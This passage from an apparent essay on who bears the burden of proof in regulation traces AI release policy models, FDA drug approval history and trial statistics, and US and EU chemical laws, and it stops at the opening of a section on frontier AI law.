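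They prefer limiting the number of users to taxing the damage because developers may sincerely be more optimistic than the regulator. If the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance of $1 billion in damage, it expects the developer to owe $100 million on average. A developer who thinks the chance is 0.1 percent expects to owe only $1 million, and will release the system too early. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would have a reason to lie. A limit on users works whatever the developer believes.

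Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

In one model, if a release can't be reversed, the regulator simply compares its expected benefits with its expected harms. This seems to overlook the option of a small trial. Even an irreversible release can be worth trying on a small scale, such as with 5 percent of customers, if the harm stays small too.

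In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people can learn about both by using it and as time passes. Under the policy they study, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, given what is publicly known, and forbids companies to go faster. It revises this limit as evidence comes in. Companies may know things the regulator doesn't, and they can still go more slowly. The model assumes that a company gains more from success, or loses less from failure, than society does, so if a company wants to hold back, society should want it to as well. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, and that this is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

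In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter seems premature in hindsight, because later systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. What people learned supports their view better than the lack of harm does, since a good outcome is only weak evidence that a risk was worth taking.

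### When to demand proof

Regulators can't always get the evidence they need by waiting or by watching a technology in use. Often somebody has to pay for research, and a delay is wasted if nobody does any. Putting the burden of proof on the company can make the delay useful because it gives the company a reason to do the research. As a way of getting evidence, this burden is reasonable only if the evidence is worth more than it costs.

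In the two-period example, waiting is worth 0.4 more than approving the product now. That figure already accounts for the benefits people lose by waiting, so the regulator should demand proof only if the research would cost less than 0.4. Imperfect research is worth less. If a test never flags a safe product but misses some harmful ones, it has to catch more than 71 percent of harmful products to justify the delay, even if the test is free. If it costs 0.1, it has to catch more than 79 percent.

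If no feasible research could tell a safe product from a harmful one, demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban. The ban may still be right, as it would be in the example if the chance of harm were above 13 percent. But the regulator should then argue that the expected harm is greater than the benefit, or that the people exposed haven't agreed to the risk, instead of suggesting that the company could get approval by doing more tests.

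When evidence comes mostly from use, a company could be required to prove its case before each expansion. It might serve a few thousand people first, then a few million if the results are good. But if the first few thousand users could cause the whole disaster, the evidence has to come from the laboratory, theory or similar products.

All these calculations may be too favorable to new technologies. Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, argues that every formal model leaves something out and that the resulting estimates are generally too optimistic, especially for poorly understood problems. For example, if the possible loss is really 20 instead of 15, the expected value of approving the product now falls from 0.5 to zero. This is a reason to demand better evidence for unfamiliar products, but people can also overlook benefits and the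 drawbacks of waiting, such as losing the market to a less careful rival. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

A regulator also has to know when to stop asking for more evidence. Suppose the first period's research lowers the chance of harm from 10 to 3 percent without settling whether the product is harmful. Approving the product for the second period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. The regulator should approve it, because no benefits would remain by the time another study was finished.

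## How does drug approval place the burden of proof, and with what results?

Anyone who wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first has to prove that it is safe and that it works. Before 1938, companies had to prove neither. Congress moved the burden of proof onto them in two steps, each after a disaster.

### From sale by default to proof

Under a 1906 law, a company could sell a new drug without testing it or asking permission. The government could act against false labels, but from 1912 it had to prove that the seller intended to defraud buyers before it could stop false claims about what a drug cured. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* shows how hard this was to prove with the case of Banbar, a supposed cure for diabetes that contained milk sugar and horsetail. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the government went to court in the 1930s, the maker produced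 letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law didn't require any. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label said "elixir," which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

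Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This gave companies the burden of production, but sale was still the default. A company could sell its drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

The second step followed the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in many countries prescribed this sedative for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, a newly hired FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the company's safety data incomplete. She refused to approve the drug despite increasing pressure from the company, according to Clarke's *50 Years*. About 20,000 American patients took it anyway, because the company had given doctors samples to try out.

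Under the 1938 law, thalidomide stayed off the American market only because a reviewer kept objecting. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The same law made companies prove that their drugs work. This requirement came out of Senate hearings on the drug industry and had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous whether or not it helped people sleep. Experts at the hearings described how poor most drug testing was. The FDA's chief lawyer later recalled that companies would give samples to a doctor and submit the reply as evidence: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

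The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Junod notes that this sounds less demanding than a preponderance of the evidence, and that lawyers think Congress deliberately avoided a stronger term. The law is strict mainly about the kind of evidence. It has to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, so letters from doctors no longer count.

The FDA also had to review drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 without proof that they worked. When the agency proposed to withdraw a drug, the manufacturer could request a hearing, but rules from 1970 required the manufacturer to first produce positive results from at least two clinical studies. By the end of 1971, the FDA had ruled on dozens of requests and found the data insufficient in all of them. Because those companies failed to meet this burden of production, the FDA never had to prove at a hearing that their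 drugs were ineffective.

### How companies test a drug

A company testing a new drug must justify each larger trial with evidence from a smaller group. Before it can give the drug to people at all, it must submit animal data. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people and looks for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives a first idea of whether the drug works. In Phase 3, researchers typically assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo.

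FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019) explains that all drugs have side effects, so the agency decides whether a drug is "safe" by asking whether its benefits outweigh its risks. It may want a larger and more certain benefit from a riskier drug. This is close to a decision threshold that depends on the stakes.

The usual test of effectiveness is less flexible. A trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would produce a result at least as favorable by luck no more than 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA long interpreted the 1962 law as generally requiring two trials, "each convincing on its own." If the trials are independent, the chance that an ineffective drug passes both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

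### What 1 in 1,600 means

This is the probability that a useless drug will pass, which is different from the probability that a drug that has passed is useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which only 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. The first trial passes 90 of the working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so 20 percent of the drugs that pass don't work. After a second trial, 81 working drugs remain, along with an average of 0.56 useless ones. The share of useless drugs is then 0.7 percent, about 11 times 1 in 1,600. With other priors, the shares are as follows:

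| Prior probability that a drug works | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |

The second trial matters most when few of the drugs that companies test are good. But it also keeps some good drugs from patients, nine in the example.

The figure of 1 in 1,600 also depends on the two trials being independent and on the company running only two. If a company ran five trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two, its chance of success would be about 1 in 170. The FDA guards against this by considering all the relevant trials, including failed ones. A flaw that both trials share is harder to guard against. For example, if both compare a new drug with an outdated treatment, both may make the drug look better than it is.

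### What the burden costs

*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates that a single late-stage trial costs $30 million to $150 million and that a new drug easily takes more than seven years to reach the market. This expense and delay keep some useful drugs from being developed. If a trial costs $100 million and the drug has an even chance of passing, the company needs to earn at least $200 million from an approved drug to break even. For a disease with 2,000 patients, that is $100,000 per patient, before other costs.

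Delaying approval can also cause deaths. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and a second trial delays it by two years, 10,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA is too cautious because journalists can identify the victims of a bad drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one are in an "invisible graveyard." This account of the agency's incentives is plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how many patients die waiting.

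In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses. He predicted how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law, based on the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones.

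Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. They also questioned whether Peltzman should have measured a drug's benefit by what people were willing to pay, since the law was meant to help people who couldn't tell whether a drug worked. A 1978 comparison with Britain by the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but further in the United States. The law therefore probably caused some but not all of the decline. How much this harmed patients is much less certain, because a count of new drugs gives a breakthrough the same weight as a slight variation on an old drug.

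### Should the standard depend on the disease?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which error rate would harm patients least for each of 25 leading causes of death, using a method set out in an earlier version of the paper (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). They assumed that a drug either works to a specified degree or has side effects and no benefit, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. A false approval exposes patients to the side effects, while a false refusal leaves them with the disease.

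To compare these harms, they use American health statistics to rate the severity of each disease from 0 to 1:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease)

A year lived with a more severe disability counts for more. Pancreatic cancer has a weight of 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. The calculation also includes the harm a useless drug does to people in the trial and the harm to everyone who has to wait while researchers test an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo then look for the trial size and approval threshold that minimize expected harm.

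| Disease | Severity | Recommended chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version recommends rates of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The recommended rate would be even lower for a truly mild disease. All these figures are for a single trial. A useless drug has only a 0.06 percent chance of passing two ordinary trials, so the traditional two-trial requirement was much stricter than the analysis recommends, even for prostate cancer.

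The recommendation for pancreatic cancer is less cautious than it may look. With an even prior, the regulator should approve a drug if

P(results given it works) / P(results given it doesn't) > 0.07 / severity

Pancreatic cancer is so much worse than the side effects that the regulator would approve a drug even if the results were nine times as likely for a useless drug as for a working one. For prostate cancer, the results would have to be at least 1.4 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't.

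I think the case for varying the standard is convincing, but the exact rates depend heavily on the prior assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not. If only one in ten drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the required ratio would be nine times as high, and the recommended error rate for a trial of the same size would fall from 27.9 percent to about 8.5 percent. A lenient test would also lower the prior by attracting more useless drugs, as in Tetenov's model.

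### How the standard already bends

The FDA makes exceptions for serious diseases. Under *accelerated approval*, a company can show that its drug affects a measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, such as tumor size, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Accelerated approval mainly changes what the company has to prove before sale, since it still needs substantial evidence that the drug affects the measure.

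This can work very well. In 2001, the FDA approved imatinib, a leukemia drug, on the basis of patients' blood counts, and national statistics later showed a large fall in mortality. It can also leave an ineffective drug on sale for years. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. According to a follow-up trial reported in 2019, it didn't work, but the default favors the company again once a drug is on sale, and the agency didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

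In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency authorized hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorization in June, after further evidence suggested the drug was unlikely to help them. The weak standard did limited damage in this case because the agency could reverse its decision quickly.

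The FDA can accept evidence of effectiveness from animals when it would be unethical to test a treatment on people, as with an antidote to a nerve agent. In February 2026, it also proposed a framework for treatments designed for individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Nobody can run a large trial of a drug made for one person, so the agency would rely more on a convincing explanation of how the drug works.

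Evidence collection continues after approval. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26 percent chance of including at least one case, but a million users would have about 100. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to record such problems and report them promptly, and the FDA has had the power to withdraw drugs.

### What changed in 2026

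In January 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a drug trial. A trial could succeed if the posterior probability of a large enough benefit exceeded a threshold agreed between the company and the agency. They could set the threshold to keep the usual 2.5 percent error rate, base it directly on how much risk of ineffectiveness is acceptable, or choose it to minimize the expected loss from false approvals and false refusals, as Isakov and colleagues do.

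The burden is on the company to specify and justify its prior in advance, and the draft calls for early agreement with the agency. The prior can draw on earlier trials, as it did for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022. It can also be skeptical, for instance if several similar drugs have failed, though according to the draft this hasn't been standard practice.

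The following month, FDA commissioner Makary and Prasad, then head of the agency's center for biologics, announced that the new default would be one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" instead of two trials. They argue that requiring two made sense when companies tested substances with little scientific promise, but that researchers now often understand how a drug works before the final trial. They add that two badly designed trials can both give wrong results. The agency may still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear or if the first trial measured only a short-term effect.

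The change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress had allowed approval based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and single trials already supported most approvals of cancer drugs. But Prasad and Makary wanted to change the default because defaults influence what companies plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

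Under FDA's more detailed June draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a company can combine one good trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug for a closely related disease, or a "highly persuasive" trial with evidence from earlier phases. The acceptable error rate under the draft depends on the prior probability that the drug works, so 2.5 percent may be too lenient for a poorly understood disease. In the notice announcing the draft, FDA accepts somewhat more uncertainty in certain critical settings because refusing or delaying an effective treatment is also a risk. Neither the January nor the June draft is binding or changes the 1962 standard of substantial evidence.

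Latham & Watkins' *FDA revises draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* points out that the 2019 draft called two trials more convincing than one, while the new draft says only that independent trials can help provide strong evidence. The older wording is right if the trials are equally good. In the worked example, a working drug is 36 times as likely to pass a trial as a useless one, so confirmatory evidence can replace the second trial only if it is equally strong. The agency also has to avoid counting that evidence twice. If the 10 percent prior is the share of working drugs among those with promising early results, it already reflects those results, and they can't raise it again.

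### Why the system works for drugs

Some people propose an FDA for AI. Whether a similar system could work for other technologies depends on how much they have in common with drugs. The FDA reviews many drugs, so it can use past successes and failures to estimate a prior and to check whether its rules work. A 2.5 percent error rate is useful to an agency that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, but much less useful for a decision that will be made only once.

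Companies can also test drugs without putting everyone at risk, because a dangerous drug won't spread by itself. A drug can harm people other than the patient, as thalidomide harmed children whose mothers had taken it, but doctors could prevent further harm by no longer giving out the drug. Trial participants have also agreed to take the risk, at least since the 1962 law required their informed consent.

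Researchers can usually measure whether a drug works by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who don't. The risk of a rare disaster is much harder to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a disaster happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, researchers need about 3,000 independent cases without one. A drug company can find that many patients, but researchers can't observe 3,000 independent releases of a technology that affects the whole world.

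## What happened when chemical laws moved the burden of proof?

Chemical laws have put the burden of proof on the government in some places and on companies in others. In the United States, a 1976 law let companies go on selling existing chemicals unless the government proved them dangerous. Since 2007, the European Union has required companies to file safety data first. The two laws cover many of the same substances, so comparing them gives some idea of the effect of shifting the burden of proof.

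### Existing chemicals under the 1976 act

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) first inventory under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 listed about 62,000 chemicals. Companies could keep selling these unless EPA showed that they presented an "unreasonable risk." A company with a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days before making it and could go ahead if EPA didn't object, much as under the 1938 drug law. The company had to hand over any safety data it already had but didn't have to run any tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety tests.

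EPA could order a company to test an existing chemical, but it generally first needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. By 2005, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Congress itself had ordered restrictions on one of the five, the industrial chemicals called PCBs.

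EPA did much more about new chemicals. It had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 that companies had submitted, or about 11 percent. The agency had to justify these restrictions too, but it could do so before anyone had built a factory or come to depend on the product.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos was the act's most important test, because nobody doubted that it caused cancer. EPA started work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million, which is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

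Companies challenged the rule, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Under the act, EPA could impose only the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The court therefore held that EPA had to consider every milder option, such as warning labels and stricter workplace rules, and show that none would be enough. EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action, and the court remarked that few products are so safe that banning them "would not make the world still safer."

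The court had a point about comparing options. Suppose a ban would save 200 lives for $800 million, while better ventilation would save 150 for $200 million. The ban costs $4 million per life saved compared with doing nothing, but $12 million for each of the 50 additional lives it saves compared with ventilation. A regulator needs to know this before choosing a ban. But the act also barred EPA from imposing a ban if a milder rule would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, even if saving the additional lives was well worth the cost.

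The Fifth Circuit also objected that EPA had refused to assess the products that would replace asbestos, although some of the likely substitutes were known carcinogens. EPA had argued that it shouldn't wait to measure the risks of every replacement before acting on a well-known danger. The court replied that the agency couldn't even show that its ban would make workplaces safer. Some of the bans were also very expensive. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA defended it by pointing to lives saved after 2000, but it had not tried to count them.

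After the ruling, only a few asbestos products, including flooring felt and some kinds of paper, remained banned, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. New uses of asbestos also stayed illegal. The agency gave up on bans under the old act, which Rothschild (2024) says people long considered "a dead letter."

The act put the burden of persuasion on EPA and also required the agency to prove something very difficult, that nothing less than a ban would be enough. If Congress had asked EPA to show only that asbestos was dangerous, the agency could have won even with the burden of persuasion.

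### How likely does a significant risk have to be?

A decade earlier, another agency had tried to put the burden on industry without clear permission from Congress. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical in gasoline and solvents, from 10 parts per million (ppm) in the air to 1 ppm. Studies had linked benzene to leukemia, but at much higher exposures. One study found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers, compared with about 1.4 expected. It wrongly suggested that these workers had breathed 0 to 15 ppm, when levels at one of the two plants had been well over 100 ppm.

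OSHA's policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless one was clearly proven, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly meet. When it proposed lowering the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, it therefore considered whether 1 ppm was feasible, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free," and that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. Only three of the nine justices joined the passage setting out this standard. Stevens noted that Congress had put the burden on industry in some other toxic-substance laws, but not in this one. He also worried that OSHA's policy would give it power over thousands of suspected carcinogens, however small the risk.

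Stevens left OSHA to decide which risks were significant, but gave two examples. A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might well be. By that measure, benzene was a close case even on industry's figures. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years, which is a risk of about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career.

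Because the standard combines two probabilities, it can allow regulation of one chemical and forbid regulation of another that is expected to kill more people. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a chemical kills 1 in 1,000 workers and a 40 percent chance that it is harmless. The agency can regulate it, because a significant risk is more likely than not. Suppose another chemical has a 30 percent chance of killing 1 in 100 workers and is otherwise harmless. Read literally, the standard forbids regulation. But among 30,000 workers, the expected number of deaths is 18 for the first chemical and 90 for the second. The agency could avoid this result by treating a 30 percent chance of a 1 in 100 risk as a risk of 3 in 1,000, which is significant by Stevens's example. The opinion may allow this, since it lets OSHA make cautious assumptions if "reputable scientific thought" supports them.

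OSHA then did the calculation it had avoided, estimating in 1987 that exposure to 10 ppm over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. It set the limit at 1 ppm again, so the burden of proof had led to better evidence but the same limit. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures above 1 ppm during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukemia deaths. But the decision also affected later rules, and if OSHA had never had to estimate risks, it might have imposed some very expensive rules for little benefit.

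### What changed in 2016

Companies used to be able to start producing a new chemical if EPA's review deadline passed without action. In 2016, Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act to require a finding from EPA first. If EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If EPA has too little information to tell, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it gets more, so inconclusive evidence now counts against the company.

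For existing chemicals, the burden of persuasion stayed with EPA, but the agency's task became easier. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though not when choosing what to do about it. EPA can also order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. EPA must keep at least 20 risk evaluations under way and finish each within about three years.

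The new default delayed new chemicals. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that EPA had met the 90-day deadline for reviewing them less than 10 percent of the time since 2017. The head of EPA's chemicals office told Congress in 2022 that the agency had less than half the resources it needed for these reviews. Such delays can be dangerous if the new chemical would have replaced a more harmful one.

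EPA became much more active on existing chemicals. By 2005, it had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 2024 alone, it issued five major rules, on asbestos and four solvents. The asbestos rule banned the only type companies still imported, 35 years after EPA first tried to ban asbestos. Clean Water Action's *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby* cites the bans on two of the solvents, trichloroethylene and methylene chloride, as evidence that the law is working.

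That evidence weakened in September 2026, when the same appeals court that had rejected the 1989 asbestos ban threw out the 2024 methylene chloride rule, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision* that the court found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and lacking in substantial evidence. The court also held that EPA can't play down information in its own record without a strong justification. Removing the "least burdensome" clause therefore didn't prevent the court from rejecting a rule over its scientific basis.

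Congress considered changing the act again in 2026. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the act. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) says the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees that companies pay EPA, but probably won't make larger changes.

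### No data, no market

About 100,000 chemicals were already on the European market in 1981, and companies could keep selling them without new tests. From 1993, national authorities had to assess the most worrying ones themselves. They had not finished assessing all 141 chemicals they chose as priorities when a new law replaced this system in 2007.

That law is called REACH, short for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Its supporters based it partly on the precautionary principle, but the burden of proof varies from stage to stage.

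*Registration* applies to nearly every substance that a company makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The company has to file a dossier on the substance's properties, and larger quantities require more tests. From ten tonnes a year, the company must also assess how people can use the substance safely. The rule is "no data, no market," so the company has the burden of production. But the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks that the dossier is complete and then lets the company sell the substance without deciding whether it is safe.

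*Authorisation* covers substances "of very high concern," such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. The authorities must show that a substance belongs in this group, and the European Commission then decides whether to put it on the authorisation list. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

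A case about paint shows that the applicant's burden of proof can decide the outcome. In 2016, the Commission allowed a company to keep selling two lead pigments used in products such as road markings. Sweden objected that safer pigments were available. The EU's General Court annulled the permission in 2019 because the company had to prove that no suitable alternative existed, and the Commission had granted permission despite its remaining doubts. The EU's highest court upheld the judgment in 2021.

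*Restriction* can limit or ban any substance, but the burden of proof goes back to the authorities, who must show an unacceptable risk that calls for action across the EU. These cases can take years. Five countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals," in January 2023, and ECHA's committees later planned to finish their opinions in 2026.

| Law and stage | Who has to prove what | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
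|---|---|---|
| US, existing chemicals, 1976 | EPA: unreasonable risk, and no milder rule is enough | Sale continues |
| US, new chemicals, 1976 | EPA: grounds for objecting before the deadline | Sale begins |
| US, existing chemicals, since 2016 | EPA: unreasonable risk | Sale continues |
| US, new chemicals, since 2016 | EPA must make a finding, usually from the company's data | EPA restricts or prohibits the chemical |
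| REACH registration | Company: a complete dossier | Sale continues |
| REACH authorisation | Authorities: very high concern. Company: safe control, or benefits and no alternative | Use ends |
| REACH restriction | Authorities: unacceptable risk | Sale continues |

### What companies filed

By the last main registration deadline, in 2018, companies had filed about 88,000 registrations covering some 21,500 substances. The old system had selected only 141 for assessment. The Commission had predicted in 2003 that registration would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years, or roughly €100,000 per substance. It also predicted that the health benefits might be worth €50 billion over 30 years, but this figure was only an illustration, because nobody knew how much disease the chemicals were causing.

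ECHA examined 286 dossiers in detail in 2018 and found that 211 of them, or 74 percent, lacked important safety information. The share among all dossiers may be lower, since the agency often chooses ones that look suspicious. Some companies had left out a required test by arguing that a similar substance was safe, without adequate evidence that the two were similar. ECHA can demand the missing data, but the company can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime, so filing a bad dossier can be cheaper than filing a good one, at least for a few years.

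The law originally required ECHA to check only 5 percent of dossiers, so companies had little reason to expect a check. If a missing test would cost €200,000 and a company has a 5 percent chance of being checked, a fine would have to exceed €4 million to make skipping the test unprofitable, even if a check always finds the gap. If the only penalty is having to do the test later, the company gains by waiting. The EU raised the minimum to 20 percent, which would lower the fine needed to €1 million.

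REACH has led to more restrictions than the American act, but they are hard to count fairly. By 2026, its authorisation list had 59 entries and its restriction list more than 70. About 50 of the restrictions came from older European laws, under which authorities also had the burden of proof. An entry can cover one use of one substance or hundreds of substances.

A broader reform of REACH now seems unlikely. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee heard in April 2026 that the Commission would not propose a comprehensive revision. That apparently rules out major changes such as registration for polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, though the Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes. In June, EU negotiators agreed to simplify the rules on cosmetics, fertilisers and chemical labels, according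 to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026).

One possible amendment to REACH concerns mixtures. REACH mostly assesses substances one at a time, so five chemicals with the same effect could each be at 40 percent of their safe limit and together reach 200 percent. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) describes a proposal to set a limit on total risk that all the chemicals have to share. A company would then have to know what else people were exposed to before it could show its product was safe.

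### How much was due to the burden of proof?

REACH has succeeded most clearly in getting information, probably mainly because companies bear the burden of production. In the more than a decade when authorities were responsible for existing chemicals in Europe, they assessed far fewer substances than companies registered in the following decade. The comparison is imperfect, because a government assessment is usually much more thorough than a company's dossier. But authorities can at least look for the dangerous substances among some 21,500 registered ones, which they couldn't do when the data didn't exist.

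American pesticide law provides similar evidence. Companies must supply safety data to register a pesticide and keep it registered. In 1996, Congress gave EPA ten years to reassess 9,721 limits on pesticide residues in food. The agency finished nearly all of them on time and revoked or changed about 4,400. It had restricted only a handful of industrial chemicals in three decades. But pesticides are meant to kill living things, so a review should be expected to find more problems, and EPA also had a firm deadline. Some limits disappeared because no company thought the use was worth defending, which is an effect of putting the burden of proof on companies.

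The burden of persuasion made less difference than people often suggest. EPA still bore this burden in 2024, when it issued five major rules. The changes were mainly to what the agency had to prove, its power to order tests and its deadlines. The courts also mattered. The Fifth Circuit rejected the benzene limit (as the Supreme Court later did), the asbestos ban and the methylene chloride rule, and the chemicals act gives challengers some choice of appeals court. A different court might have upheld some of these rules under the same burden.

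The effect of a default also depends on the agency's resources. Suppose 1,000 chemicals are waiting for review, 50 of them are harmful, and an agency can review ten a year, chosen at random, without making mistakes. After ten years, it will have reviewed 100, including about five harmful ones. If unreviewed chemicals can stay on sale, about 45 harmful ones are still on the market. If they can't, no harmful ones are on sale, but people are going without about 855 harmless ones. A slow agency therefore causes false approvals under the first default and false refusals under the second, and a bigger budget would reduce either kind of error. REACH avoids most of the false refusals by letting companies sell once they have filed, but harmful chemicals stay on sale until somebody acts on the data.

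Restricting a chemical helps less if companies replace it with a similar one. The EU restricted bisphenol A, which can disrupt hormones, in receipt paper from 2020, and many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S. In 2023, ECHA identified bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern too. Bisphenol S was already registered, so requiring companies to file data hadn't been enough to stop the switch. In 2009, the US EPA allowed a company to introduce GenX as a replacement for PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make nonstick coatings. Researchers later found GenX in drinking water in North Carolina.

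Regulators can reduce this problem by assessing related chemicals as a group, as the five countries want to do with PFAS. A company would then have to show that its chemical is different enough from the others to deserve an exception. In Bayesian terms, the group serves as a reference class, and evidence that some members are harmful raises the prior probability that an untested one is too. If the group is too broad, however, it will include chemicals that resemble the dangerous ones in structure but not in effects, and companies may have no affordable way to prove the difference.

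## Who has to prove what under frontier AI law?

No law in force in the United States requires a company to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. State laws place a burden of production on large developers by requiring them to publish information about the risks. The European Union asks developers for more justification, and two proposals from 2026 would give the U.S. government a way to stop a model. All of these laws and proposals allow release by default.

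### State laws

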